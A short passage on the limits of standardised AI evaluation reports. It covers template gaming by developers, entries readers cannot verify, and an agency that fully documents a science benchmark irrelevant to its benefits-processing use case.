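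Standard forms make reports easier to compare, but filling one in can become a goal in itself. ISED considers report templates useful but wants them to stay flexible, and warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. *Evaluation Cards* doesn't give grades or set a pass mark, out of concern that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. Readers usually can't verify the entries, either. For example, an evaluator can write "three days of tuning for each model" after spending four days on one and two on the other.

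### A full report of the wrong test

Marks has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. The benefits agency could do this with GPQA-Diamond, a ready-made set of science questions. It could accurately report the model's version, the temperature, the prompt, the number of runs and the confidence interval, and anyone could repeat the test. An attentive director would see from the report that none of the questions concerned benefits, and could refuse to base a purchase on it. But the agency would still need a different test to find out whether the model gets deadlines right.
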